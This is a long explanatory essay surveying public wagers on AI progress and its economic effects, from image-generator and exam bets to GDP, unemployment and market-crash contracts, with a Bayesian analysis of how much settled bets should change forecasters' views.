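People were still arguing about AGI years after the concessions. According to R&D World, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, told an audience at the Royal Society in London in October 2025 that society was making a trillion-dollar bet that AGI is close, a premise he thought rested on a confusion.

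### Five pictures

People had a similar argument about image generators. In June 2022 OpenAI's DALL-E 2 could draw an astronaut, a fox and lipstick, but tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut when asked to put it on the fox. The blogger Scott Alexander expected such mistakes to disappear within a few months of further research. A reader called Vitor replied that really solving the problem seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a human-level AI.

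Alexander, in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, gives the terms. On 1 June 2025, the best image generator would get ten attempts at each of five descriptions:

- a stained-glass woman in a library, with a raven on her shoulder that holds a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail through a desert
- an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick
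- a pixel-art farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

Alexander would win if, for three of the five, at least one image was right in every detail. He said the stake was $100, but Surge AI, a company that labels data for AI developers, said it was $3,000. The writer Gwern would settle any dispute.

Alexander claimed victory after three months, in a post called *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. In his view, Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Readers protested, and Surge AI's founder, Edwin Chen, asked his professional labellers to check. They accepted only the cat. The bell looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew the claim and agreed to wait.

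| Date | Best image generator | Score out of 5 | Who scored it |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3, corrected to 1 | Alexander, then Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 or 4 | Alexander, a reader |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, confirmed by Gwern |

The scores for December 2024 differ because *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* rejected only the raven image, while Alexander also rejected the fox because he saw no lipstick on it. Either score would have won the bet. Careful people could disagree about an image even when the description was this simple, so a named judge was useful.

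Forecasters who shared Alexander's optimism misjudged the timing. The forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) stood at 90%, but the answer was no. Alexander first forecast that it would take a few months. By Chen's scoring, the best generators still failed after a year and a half, but Alexander won because his bet allowed three years.

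Alexander may not have won the argument behind the bet. After the 2024 check, Chen asked how well the bet "really" measured an AI's understanding of images, since the descriptions weren't very detailed. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander had good grounds for claiming the bet, but disputed the suggestion that AI had mastered compositionality, the ability to build a whole correctly out of its parts. Alexander supplied some evidence against his own side. He asked GPT-4o for a picture of a fox with lipstick, a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth, and the model got it wrong. He suspects it runs out of something like working memory, as a person would after hearing the request once. Vitor was wrong to predict that AI would fail on the five descriptions, but he could still maintain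 that five short descriptions didn't cover the whole problem.

### Caplan's exams

Barnett had changed sides by January 2023, two months before he conceded his own bet. ChatGPT had just scored a D on Caplan's labour economics midterm, and Caplan believed that at least 95% of new technologies fall far short of what was promised. Barnett offered to bet that AI would soon do better. Barnett notes in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A* that Caplan had won 24 bets in a row at the time.

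Caplan's *AI Bet!* gives the terms of his bet with Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterm exams to an AI of Barnett's choice and grade the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A- on at least five exams. Otherwise he loses his $500 stake, which he paid in advance. Since Caplan is both bettor and examiner, Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, who may replace an unfair exam with an older one. If Tabarrok excludes more than four exams, the bet is cancelled.

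Less than three months after ChatGPT nearly failed Caplan's midterm exam, GPT-4 got an A on it. It scored 73 out of 100, which would have been the fourth-best result in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan first suspected that the training data included his blog post with the model answers. He therefore tested GPT-4 on an exam for a course he had never taught before. In *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*, he reports that it got the top score, with 74 out of 90.

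"Base rates have clearly failed me", Caplan wrote. He would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later and an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If each exam in 2029 independently had an even chance of an A, the chance of at least five As in six would be 7/64, or 11%, and an even-money bet would have been excellent for him. After seeing GPT-4's result, he put his chance of winning at 10–15%. If the exams are again treated as independent, that corresponds to about a 90% chance of an A on each.

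Caplan nevertheless refused to concede, because he might still get lucky and because inflation keeps reducing the real value of what he would owe. The bet remains open until 2029.

Caplan had meant to test whether enthusiasm for AI was a "mass hysteria", and he publicly changed his mind about that before paying anything. Passing an exam is a weak milestone for economic usefulness. One reader had already objected that it has little value except to students who want to cheat. Another, parodying Caplan's view of education, joked that studies find little overlap between what AIs do in school and the skills they need at work.

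### Ten tasks by the end of 2027

Marcus has tried to write a bet on AI milestones that good test scores alone could not win. In December 2024 he made one with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI and expected rapid progress. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks of increasing difficulty.

An ordinary adult might manage four of the tasks. The AI must follow a new film, with its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it, then do the same with a new novel. It must also write short biographies and obituaries as good as those in the *New York Times* without making anything up, and learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours.

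Two tasks need an expert. The AI must write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases, and produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description.

The last four would be hard even for the most talented people. With little or no human help, the AI must write books that could win a Pulitzer Prize and screenplays that could win an Oscar, and make scientific discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. It must also translate published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

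Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of the ten by the end of 2027. Marcus would then give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage would give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even on average. But both men have promised to donate their own sum whoever wins, so the result decides only who picks the charity. Marcus added that nobody should infer his beliefs from the odds.

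Both agree that eight successes would be strong evidence that AI had become general, but AI could become general without achieving all eight. Even if AI managed all seven of the other tasks, Brundage would still need it to produce a Pulitzer-quality book, an Oscar-quality screenplay or a Nobel-quality discovery, and most people can do none of these. If an AI did every office job as well as the average employee, it could count as AGI by many definitions and Brundage could still lose the bet. The eight successes could therefore come after AGI, while Barnett and Besiroglu's milestones could come long before it.

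A panel chosen by both men will decide, and may take months. The judges will consider whether a task was feasible with about $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort, even if nobody has done it. Brundage therefore won't lose just because no company built an obituary generator, but the judges will have to estimate what AI could have done. The two men have already had to amend the proofs task after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about it. The AI must now translate all 20 papers, and the papers are limited to those whose proofs build on mathematics that computers can already check.

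The announcement names no judges, so for now there are only outside opinions. In early 2025, Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning and Brundage 17%, based on 54 forecasters. Marcus predicted that no single system would manage more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, and the blogger Jessica Taylor graded that prediction as correct. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor thought AI could perhaps pass the reading task, but not any four of the ten.

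The creative tasks look like the largest obstacle. *Hurtling through 2026* checks a forecaster's own predictions with the help of two AI models, Sol and Fable. One prediction concerned whether AI could turn a one-paragraph prompt into a text adventure with ten hours of play, as good as an admired existing game. Both models agreed that AI had clearly not reached this yet. This is a single informal judgement made by AI models, but the standard for the game seems no higher than the standard for winning a Pulitzer.

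### Offers to Elon Musk

Several of the ten tasks come from an earlier bet that Marcus offered Elon Musk. In May 2022 Musk said that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it would not. Musk would win if AI could do three of five things: understand films, understand novels, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write the 10,000 lines of code and translate the proofs. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) report in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong* that other experts had raised the pool to $500,000 within days and that Musk had not replied.

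In 2024 Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. Marcus challenged him again, and told him in an open letter, *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, that an investor had offered to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk does not appear to have taken up either offer.

Musk might well have won the first bet and lost the second. In early 2025 Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that more than two of Marcus's proposed achievements would come before 2030, which seems to be the threshold in the 2022 offer. Taylor graded Musk's prediction for 2025 as "mostly false", though she found it hard to judge because AI is so much better at some things than at others. Marcus was sceptical both times, but his first offer allowed more than seven years for AI to do three specific things, while his second allowed less than two for it to surpass every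 human.

### Kapor and Kurzweil

The oldest of the open bets dates from 2002, when Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, bet the futurist Ray Kurzweil that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In that test, a judge holds typed conversations with a machine and with people and tries to tell which is which. Chatbots can fool many people for a few minutes, so Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on two-hour interviews with each candidate. The Long Now Foundation hosts the bet, and its co-founder Kevin Kelly offered to list Marcus's challenge to Musk alongside it.

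The main doubt is again what a pass would mean. In the Loebner Prize, a contest that staged Turing tests for many years, imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges. A very capable AI could also fail the test by knowing too much or answering too fast, unless its makers trained it to hide this.

### Who has been winning

The side that expected more from AI won every settled bet here. The winners were Yudkowsky, Tomás B., Helm-Burger and Alexander. Caplan bet on the other side and expects to lose. His bet is unsettled only because he refuses to concede, whereas Barnett conceded his own bets once he was very likely to lose them.

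The four wins out of four are much closer to one surprise than to four. All the winners took their positions between November 2021 and June 2022, before ChatGPT, and the rapid improvement of large models that followed helped them all. The two bets with Barnett and Besiroglu even share the same seven milestones.

A different selection of cases gives nearly the opposite result. Taylor graded a collection of predictions about 2025, and most had overestimated AI. One forecaster gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, that year. Another expected AI to score 75% on a test called Humanity's Last Exam, where the best model she found reached 37.2%. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his own company would have AGI by the end of 2025. One of the exceptions was Taylor's own 2023 guess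 that AI would still fail at puzzles like a certain word game, which she marked wrong for underestimating AI's progress. She notes that people who make striking predictions about the next year tend to expect a lot from AI.

The two sets of results are compatible because the predictions differed in difficulty and timescale. The sceptics who lost had bet that AI would not meet a fairly specific standard in three to eight years, but it did. Many of the enthusiasts in Taylor's list expected AI to meet a much higher standard within twelve months, and it did not improve that fast.

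Besiroglu has since joined Barnett on the other side. In 2025 he bet Litt, at 3:1 odds in his own favour, that within five years AI will be able to write number theory papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, for at most $100,000 each.

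## How are bets on AI's economic effects written, and where do they stand?

People who disagree about AI's economic effects have started to bet on economic statistics as well as on exams and contests, because an AI can win a mathematics medal without changing anyone's income. In August 2026, five people put $300,000 on whether the American economy will grow explosively by the end of 2033, in a contract called *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026).

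The economist Benjamin Moll proposed the bet on X, and the philosopher William MacAskill suggested terms the same day. It consists of three separate bets at 4:1:

| Bets on fast growth | Stake | Bets against | Stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| William MacAskill | $10,000 | Benjamin Moll | $40,000 |
| Samuel Albanie | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |
| Tom Cohen | $25,000 | Andrew Ho | $100,000 |

The fast-growth side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above its previous peak. Real GDP is the value of everything the economy produces, adjusted for inflation. The previous peak is the highest level in any quarter at least a year earlier. In a steadily growing economy, that is the level a year before, so the fast-growth side needs 15% growth in a year, compared with the normal rate of about 2%.

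The bet's condition doesn't mention AI, so the parties won't have to argue about what caused any growth. Tabarrok, who called bets a tax on bullshit, wrote in Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) that he didn't think either side was bullshitting, but he would side with Moll.

### What the clauses prevent

Moll wanted to exclude recoveries from a recession, so the contract measures growth from the previous peak. Suppose GDP per person falls from 100 to 85 in a slump and climbs back to 98 a year later. It has grown by 15.3% in that year but is still below its peak. To count under the contract, it would have to reach 115.

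MacAskill added a clause that only human beings count as people. If AI systems doubled economic output, but statisticians counted as many AIs as humans in the population, official GDP per head would not change. The clause prevents the side betting on fast growth from losing because of such a change in definition.

Another clause deals with revisions to GDP figures. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, publishes three estimates for each quarter within about three months and can revise them years later. The bet settles as soon as any release shows enough growth, and later revisions don't reopen it. But if a release shows growth between 14.5% and 15.5%, the parties wait for the third estimate. A first estimate of 15.2% that fell to 14.8% by the third would not win the bet, but a first estimate of 15.6% would win it at once, even if the true figure turned out to be 14%.

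The parties also adjust the stakes for changes in consumer prices since August 2026. At 3% inflation, MacAskill would owe Moll about $12,500 in early 2034 instead of $10,000. Without this clause, the side that pays last would pay in dollars that buy less.

If GDP per person grew by 14% every year from 2026 to 2033, Americans would be two and a half times as rich by the end, but Moll and Ho would still win the bet. Any threshold creates cases like this, and a win like that should not count as support for the view that AI changes little.

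The contract relies on the parties' honour for payment. Nobody deposits money, so nobody loses interest, which was the optimist's main cost in a prepaid bet. But Albanie and Cohen have to trust that Ho will be able to pay $200,000, possibly at short notice. The contract also doesn't cover the death of any party, and if the result is unclear, the parties will choose a neutral arbiter later. By then each will know which candidate would favour them, so it would have been safer to name someone in August 2026, when neither side knew what the dispute would be about.

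### What the 20% hides

The implied probability of 20% treats a dollar as equally valuable whoever wins, but the fast-growth side collects only if the country has become much richer. Let w be the value to the winner of a dollar in a boom, compared with a dollar if there is no boom. Someone who stakes $1 to win $4 breaks even if the probability p of fast growth satisfies

4wp = 1 − p, so p = 1/(1 + 4w).

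| Value of a dollar in a boom (w) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 1 | 20% |
| 1/2 | 33% |
| 1/4 | 50% |
| 1/10 | 71% |

If a dollar is worth half as much in a boom, Albanie should turn down the bet unless he puts the chance of fast growth above 33%. If Ho lost, he would pay in dollars that matter less to him, so he should be happy to bet against a boom even if he gave it a 30% chance. If both value money this way, the 4:1 odds imply a 33% chance of a boom, rather than the 20% implied by the contract alone.

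How far w falls depends on the winner's circumstances. If doubling someone's spending halves the value of their next dollar, a person who is 15% richer values a dollar only 13% less, and the break-even probability is 22%. The bet pays out in the first year of explosive growth, so the winners might not be much richer yet. But if they expect the boom to continue, they can plan on being richer later, and the money will matter less to them. Someone who lives on a salary and expects AI to push wages down might need the money more in a boom, so their w could be above 1.

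The odds also don't reflect the views of people who expect AI to cause human extinction before it speeds up GDP growth. Suppose someone sees a 10% chance of fast growth by 2033, a 20% chance of extinction first, and a 70% chance of neither. They see a 30% chance that AI will cause one of these two outcomes, well above the 20% implied by the odds. But if they stake $10,000, they expect to lose 0.70 × $10,000 − 0.10 × $40,000 = $3,000, because they can't collect any winnings if humanity is extinct. If they refused the bet for this reason, they would look sceptical about AI.

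MacAskill avoids part of the problem because, if he wins, the $40,000 goes to a charity that works on AI safety or other existential risks. Such a charity might need money more urgently when AI is advancing fast enough to raise GDP by 15%. If a dollar would be worth twice as much to the charity in that case, MacAskill's break-even probability falls to 11%. It would rise again if people who had become rich from AI were already giving these charities more than they could use, or if the money came too late to reduce the danger. The contract is also unclear about who picks the charity, because Moll must pay one "he chooses" and "he" could be either man.

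### Stakes that grow with the economy

Two earlier growth bets deal with cheap money differently. In 2023 Barnett, who had just conceded that AI was improving faster than he expected, bet Sanders and Caplan that it would bring explosive growth by 2043. Caplan gives the terms of both bets in *Explosive Growth Bet*.

If world output exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043, Caplan will owe Barnett the current value of $2,000 invested in the S&P 500 share index in July 2023. Otherwise, Barnett will owe Caplan the value of $500 invested on the same day. Caplan explained that a fixed $2,000 would be a trivial sum in 2043 if Barnett was right. Sanders and Barnett made a similar bet for twice these stakes, which Barnett also wins if the world's energy consumption passes the same threshold.

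This works if shares rise with everything else. Suppose the index triples by 2043 without a boom and rises sixfold with one, and a dollar is worth half as much in the boom. Barnett's $500 stake would then cost him $1,500 if he lost, while Caplan's $2,000 would bring him $12,000 if he won, worth as much to him as $6,000 without the boom. The ratio is again 4:1, so Barnett breaks even if the chance of a boom is 20%. The stakes in the August 2026 contract are adjusted only for consumer prices, so they don't include this correction.

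Caplan thinks Barnett underestimates bottlenecks, especially political ones. He asks how world output could "more than double in a year" when a building permit can take a decade. But he loses the bet if output grows by just 30%, and his argument about permits is weaker against growth of that size. Output at 130% of its peak is easily confused with growth of 130%. The August 2026 contract avoids this confusion by requiring GDP to be "at least 15% higher".

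### Official figures or a judge

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, expects AI to change the world economy dramatically but can't say whether for better or worse, so he wanted a bet that covered both. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agrees to pay him $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Karnofsky pays $1,000. These stakes imply about a 17% chance that Karnofsky wins. Official statistics might miss the changes the bettors care about.

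Output would have to grow by 7.2% a year to quadruple in 20 years. At 3% a year, it would reach only 1.8 times its 2024 level. Barnett needs a year of explosive growth to win, but Karnofsky doesn't, so Caplan could lose to Karnofsky and still beat Barnett.

Karnofsky and Caplan agreed to judge output "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Karnofsky was thinking of AI systems that build enormous amounts of equipment in space for their own purposes. National statistics offices might not count that equipment, but Caplan has promised to. Caplan also decides the result, and Karnofsky cannot appeal, unlike Barnett, who can appeal to Tabarrok in the exam bet. If Caplan dies or becomes incapacitated, one of three people he has chosen will name the winner, but no money will be owed.

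Caplan judges his own bet with Karnofsky, but the terms partly make up for this. Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it "plausible" that output crossed one of the thresholds, so Caplan must concede even if he thinks it probably didn't. Caplan has also built his reputation on paying when he loses, and that reputation is worth more to him than $5,000. An unknown bettor with no such reputation to protect would have little reason to be fair.

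Combining two opposite outcomes also changes what the winnings are worth. Suppose a dollar is worth half as much to Karnofsky after a boom and twice as much after a collapse, and he thinks the two are equally likely. Then w averages 1.25, and he breaks even at 1/(1 + 5 × 1.25), or about 14%. This assumes he could still collect in a world that had lost half its output. He would win even if a nuclear war unrelated to AI caused the collapse.

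Questions about causes are harder to settle without a judge. Manifold's *By 2028, will there be a visible break in trend line* asks whether growth, unemployment or productivity will change visibly in a way that most economists attribute directly to AI. The person who wrote the question has excluded the effects of an AI bubble bursting, which would result from AI investment rather than AI itself. They will settle the question from their own impression of what economists think, so traders have to forecast that impression as well as the economy and economists' views.

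Grilo chose an official statistic, the US unemployment rate, to settle his bet with the superforecaster David Manheim (Grilo 2025, *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*). Grilo will donate $2,000 to an organisation of Manheim's choice if the rate averages more than 8% over the twelve months of 2027. Otherwise, Manheim will donate $1,000 to an organisation of Grilo's choice. Manheim can expect a gain only if the probability of unemployment averaging above 8% is more than one third.

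Manheim had first offered to bet that unemployment would go above 8% at some point before the end of 2027. Grilo's version is much harder for Manheim to win. If unemployment were 5% for half the year and 10% for the other half, the average would be 7.5% and Manheim would lose, though he would have won under his original offer.

The bet between Grilo and Manheim depends on the unemployment rate reported by FRED, a database run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. When they signed it, they had not agreed on what to do if that figure became unreliable or unavailable. A reader later asked about this. Grilo answered that the published figure would count even if it was unreliable. Manheim thought they should find an arbiter or call off the bet if the government stopped or altered the data for political reasons. The discussion ended with Grilo willing to follow Manheim's suggestion if both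 agreed that the figures had changed significantly.

Manheim's reasons for betting also show why the result will be weak evidence about AI. He expected AI to advance quickly, but he was also pessimistic about American economic policy and the chance of a recession. He described the odds as close to fair and said he mainly wanted his views on record. He also called the bet a hedge, because the money would be worth more to him if he was right, whereas a bet on a boom pays out when money is worth less to the winner.

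Erik Brynjolfsson and Robert Gordon, two economists who study productivity, have made a bet with a much lower threshold. Brynjolfsson, who expects large gains from AI, wins if output per hour in American business outside farming grows by more than 1.8% a year on average from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029; otherwise Gordon wins. One lucky rebound is unlikely to win a bet on a ten-year average, but 1.8% is so close to ordinary growth that the pandemic or the business cycle could decide the result.

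None of these bets has settled yet:

| Bettors | Outcome that wins for the first bettor or side | Deadline | Implied probability | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen against Moll and Ho | US GDP per person 15% above its peak within a year | End of 2033 | 20% | Official data, then an arbiter |
| Barnett against Caplan | World output 30% above its peak in one year | Start of 2043 | 20% | Data on world output |
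| Karnofsky against Caplan | World output four times or half its 2024 level | End of 2044 | 17% | Caplan |
| Manheim against Grilo | Average US unemployment above 8% | End of 2027 | 33% | FRED |
| Brynjolfsson against Gordon | US productivity growth above 1.8% a year | End of 2029 | 50% | Official data |

### Seventeen ways to lose

In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, who had lost patience with people who predict that AI will change everything, published *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*. He staked $5,000 on the bet and tried to define a normal economy with many numbers at once. He chose economic data because nobody has defined AGI well enough to stop people from changing the definition later.

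DeBoer would win only if 17 conditions all held on 14 February 2029. Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* lists them. They include:

- unemployment of at most 18%
- real GDP between 30% below and 35% above its level in February 2026
- productivity growth of at most 8% in any year and 20% over the three years
- an S&P 500 between 60% below and 225% above its earlier level
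- no fall of more than 45% in the combined number of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers
- less than 35% of all income going to the top 1%
- no occupational category that has lost half its jobs

Most of these limits are so wide that critics laughed at them. Unemployment could reach 17% and the economy would still count as normal under the bet. DeBoer apparently defended the limits in a comment under *AI and the Economy*, a post by the economist Arnold Kling. The pandemic had pushed unemployment to about 15% only a few years earlier, and he did not want to lose because of another disaster unrelated to AI.

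The limit on productivity is much tighter than the one on GDP. If GDP rose by 15% in one year and by 2% in each of the other two, it would end up 20% higher, well within deBoer's range. But unless people worked far more hours, productivity would also have risen by about 15% in the first year, and he would lose the bet.

The clause about occupations is the weakest. DeBoer did not specify whether he meant the 22 broad civilian groups that American statisticians use or their roughly 800 detailed occupations. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance of losing half its jobs within three years, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999²², or 2%, for the broad groups, and 1 − 0.999⁸⁰⁰, or 55%, for the detailed ones. One trader pointed to interpreters and translators, who are already losing work to AI. Kling imagined deBoer losing the bet because a small category shrank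 from 200,000 jobs to 100,000. A minimum size, such as a million jobs, would have prevented that. In *zeshen's Shortform*, zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except this one.

Manifold also had a market on the separate conditions. In April 2026 traders gave these chances that five of them would hold:

| Condition | Chance that it holds |
|---|---|
| GDP within its range | 86% |
| Jobs in the five professions | 85% |
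| Income share of the top 1% | 85% |
| Productivity growth | 78% |
| No occupation halved | 71% |

If these five conditions were independent, the chance that all of them held would be 34%. If a single upheaval would break them all, the chance could be as high as 71%. In February the market on all 17 conditions had stood at 60%, so traders evidently thought the same events would decide many of them. Kling also gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning. But he thought many or all of the conditions would fail within six or eight years, so he expected deBoer to win the bet and be wrong about AI.

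The offer does not seem to have led to a bet. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), Alexander balked and proposed ten years instead of three. That summary is not very reliable, since it dates the 15% unemployment to the 2008 financial crisis, but a longer period would fit Alexander's own writing.

In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), Alexander defined AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2034. He saw only a 25% chance that it would then take less than three years for AI to actually do half of these jobs, because companies have to adopt the technology and regulators may slow it down. In his most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031 and GDP does not take off until the late 2030s.

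One reader on Astral Codex Ten nevertheless argued that a 25% chance of AGI by 2027 should make Alexander accept 3:1 odds on collapsing employment in knowledge work by the end of that year. Another reader multiplied the 25% chance that AGI arrives by 2027 by the 25% chance that it then takes over half of knowledge work within three more years, which gives about 6%. Scenarios in which AGI arrives slightly later but takes over work faster would raise that figure a little, while deBoer's deadline, which is a year earlier, would lower it. Apart from the loose clause about occupations, Alexander could therefore agree with most of deBoer's forecast for 2029. Two people who want to test a disagreement should first write down what each expects on the settlement date, and choose a different date if their answers are nearly the same.

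Karnofsky also checked his terms against historical data. He believes he would have lost the same bet over every earlier 20-year period, so winning would mean that something new had happened. DeBoer offered to bet that no detailed occupation would lose half its jobs in three years, and he could have first looked up how often that had happened in the past.

### A crash that revenue might not show

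Bets also test the view that AI companies are overvalued. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet between Remmelt, an AI critic, and Marcus, a trader (not the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus). Remmelt stakes $5,000 on a crash by the end of 2026 against Marcus's $25,000, which implies a crash probability of about 17%. Remmelt wins if at least two of three revenue figures fall below a threshold.

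The latest figures are far above all three. They come from Sherwood News's *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) and Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026).

| Company | Remmelt needs | Reported figure |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Less than $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026 | Over $20 billion a year, in 2025 |
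| Anthropic | Less than $400 million in 2025 or 2026 | Over $65 billion a year, at the end of July 2026 |
| Nvidia, data centres only | Less than $8.5 billion in any quarter | $89 billion in the quarter to July 2026 |

The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic are annualised (recent sales projected over a whole year), while the bet counts revenue earned in a calendar year. The difference hardly matters here, because at $20 billion a year OpenAI earns more than $1.6 billion a month. For the Nvidia condition to be met, the company's data-centre revenue would have to fall by more than 90% before the end of the year. Remmelt needs two of the three conditions to be met, so he will almost certainly lose.

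Even this simple contract is ambiguous. The Nvidia condition runs "to Q4 2026", but Nvidia's financial year doesn't match the calendar year, and its fourth quarter of financial 2026 ended in January. If Nvidia's sales had collapsed in the summer, the two men could have disagreed about whether the collapse counted.

The bigger problem is that Remmelt never expected revenue to collapse. He thought it most plausible that investors would stop funding the companies' losses while customers kept paying for subscriptions. He had suggested measuring investment, but Marcus didn't want interest rates, tariffs or a general fall in the markets to decide the bet. They also considered Anthropic's valuation, but Remmelt worried that the company would wait out a bad market rather than sell shares at a lower price. They settled on revenue as a compromise, and Remmelt got better odds for accepting it.

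Remmelt first put his chance of winning at about a quarter, while Marcus put Remmelt's chance at 4%. At those probabilities, Remmelt expected to gain $2,500 and Marcus $3,800. Remmelt later lowered his estimate to one in eight, which gives him an expected loss of $1,250. But he also values the bet because he plans to spend any winnings on organising communities to resist AI companies weakened by a crash. If a dollar spent this way does 1.4 times as much good after a crash as it would without one, he breaks even at one in eight.

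He forecast that a crash would probably come by 2029, three years after the bet ends. If investors withdrew in 2028 and most customers stayed, he would have been right about the industry but still have lost the $5,000.

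## How much should one won or lost bet change anyone's mind?

If Remmelt loses his bet, onlookers should think only a little less of his forecast of a crash. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change, provided both sides have stated their probabilities in advance. It multiplies the odds between two views by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the result:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the result on the first view) / (probability of the result on the second view).

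If the ratio is 2, the result provides one bit of evidence and doubles the odds of the first view against the second. A ratio of 4 provides two bits, and a ratio of 1 provides no evidence.

Losers sometimes claim that the result was equally likely under both views, which would make the likelihood ratio 1. Meadows describes a $100 bet that the climate scientist James Hansen won when 1990 was the hottest year on all three measures used. His opponent, Ellsaesser, said that Hansen had "lucked out" and that his own opinion had not changed. Luck may well have helped Hansen, but if Ellsaesser took the bet because he thought record heat less likely than Hansen did, the result should have changed his opinion at least slightly.

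### What the Olympiad bet was worth

In the discussion under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano decided to treat Yudkowsky's forecast of an AI gold medal as exactly 16% and his own as exactly 8%, and worked out the credit in advance:

- If an AI won gold, the ratio would be 0.16/0.08 = 2, or one bit for Yudkowsky.
- If no AI did, the ratio would be 0.84/0.92 = 0.91. The odds would move by a factor of about 1.1 towards Christiano, which is about an eighth of a bit.

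Someone who had trusted Yudkowsky and Christiano equally should therefore have moved to 67% confidence in Yudkowsky after the 2025 gold medals. Without the medals, they would have moved to only 52% confidence in Christiano, because both men had thought failure more likely.

Yudkowsky would have gained more credit if he had committed to a higher probability. One reader's forecast of 30% scored 1.9 bits better than Christiano's when AI won the medals, and would have scored 0.4 bits worse if it hadn't. Christiano had asked Yudkowsky to name a higher figure beforehand if he wanted a win to count for more than a factor of two, so that Christiano could gain more if no AI won.

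A single bit is far from settling anything. Suppose an onlooker wants odds of 20:1 before calling the argument over. That takes log₂ 20, or 4.3 bits. If 16% is the right forecast, a bet of this kind yields on average

0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.131 = 0.05 bits,

so the onlooker needs about 87 of them, all independent. If 8% is right, Christiano needs about 106 to get equally far ahead. Even after 87 bets, there is still about a one in six chance that the results favour the wrong forecaster.

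Other pairs of forecasts give much faster results. The averages in the table assume that the higher forecast is right.

| Forecasts | Bits if the event happens | Bits the other way if it doesn't | Average bits per bet | Bets needed for 20:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16% and 8% | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.05 | 87 |
| 67% and 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 13 |
| 90% and 10% | 3.17 | 3.17 | 2.54 | 2 |

In each of the first two rows, one forecaster gives the event twice the probability the other does, but the kind of bet in the second row is nearly seven times as informative. Christiano made the same point to Yudkowsky, guessing that they would learn more from disagreements about more likely events.

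### A few hours of thought

Christiano first wrote that someone who had given both men equal weight should, after a gold medal, give Yudkowsky twice as much weight as Christiano. One reader illustrated this with play money. Each man starts with 1,000 units, and at odds of 9:1 Christiano stakes 333 against Yudkowsky's 37. After a gold medal, Yudkowsky has 1,333 units and Christiano has 667. Without one, Christiano has 1,037 and Yudkowsky has 963.

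Another reader thought a factor of two was far too much, since neither man had put much effort into the question. This reader would have updated by a factor of 1.05 after a gold medal and 1.005 without one. By Bayes' rule, those factors are right if the two men's general views of AI imply chances of a gold medal of about 9.5% and 9%, and the rest of the gap between 16% and 8% comes from how each man happened to guess. If so, even 61 wins in a row would bring the odds in Yudkowsky's favor to just under 20:1.

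A commenter replying to this objection added that the bet compared a few hours of Christiano's thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, while people want to know whose model of AI is right. Christiano largely agreed, writing that neither man had particularly careful views on the question. He also moved his sentence about doubling the weight into a footnote and called it unreasonable as advice.

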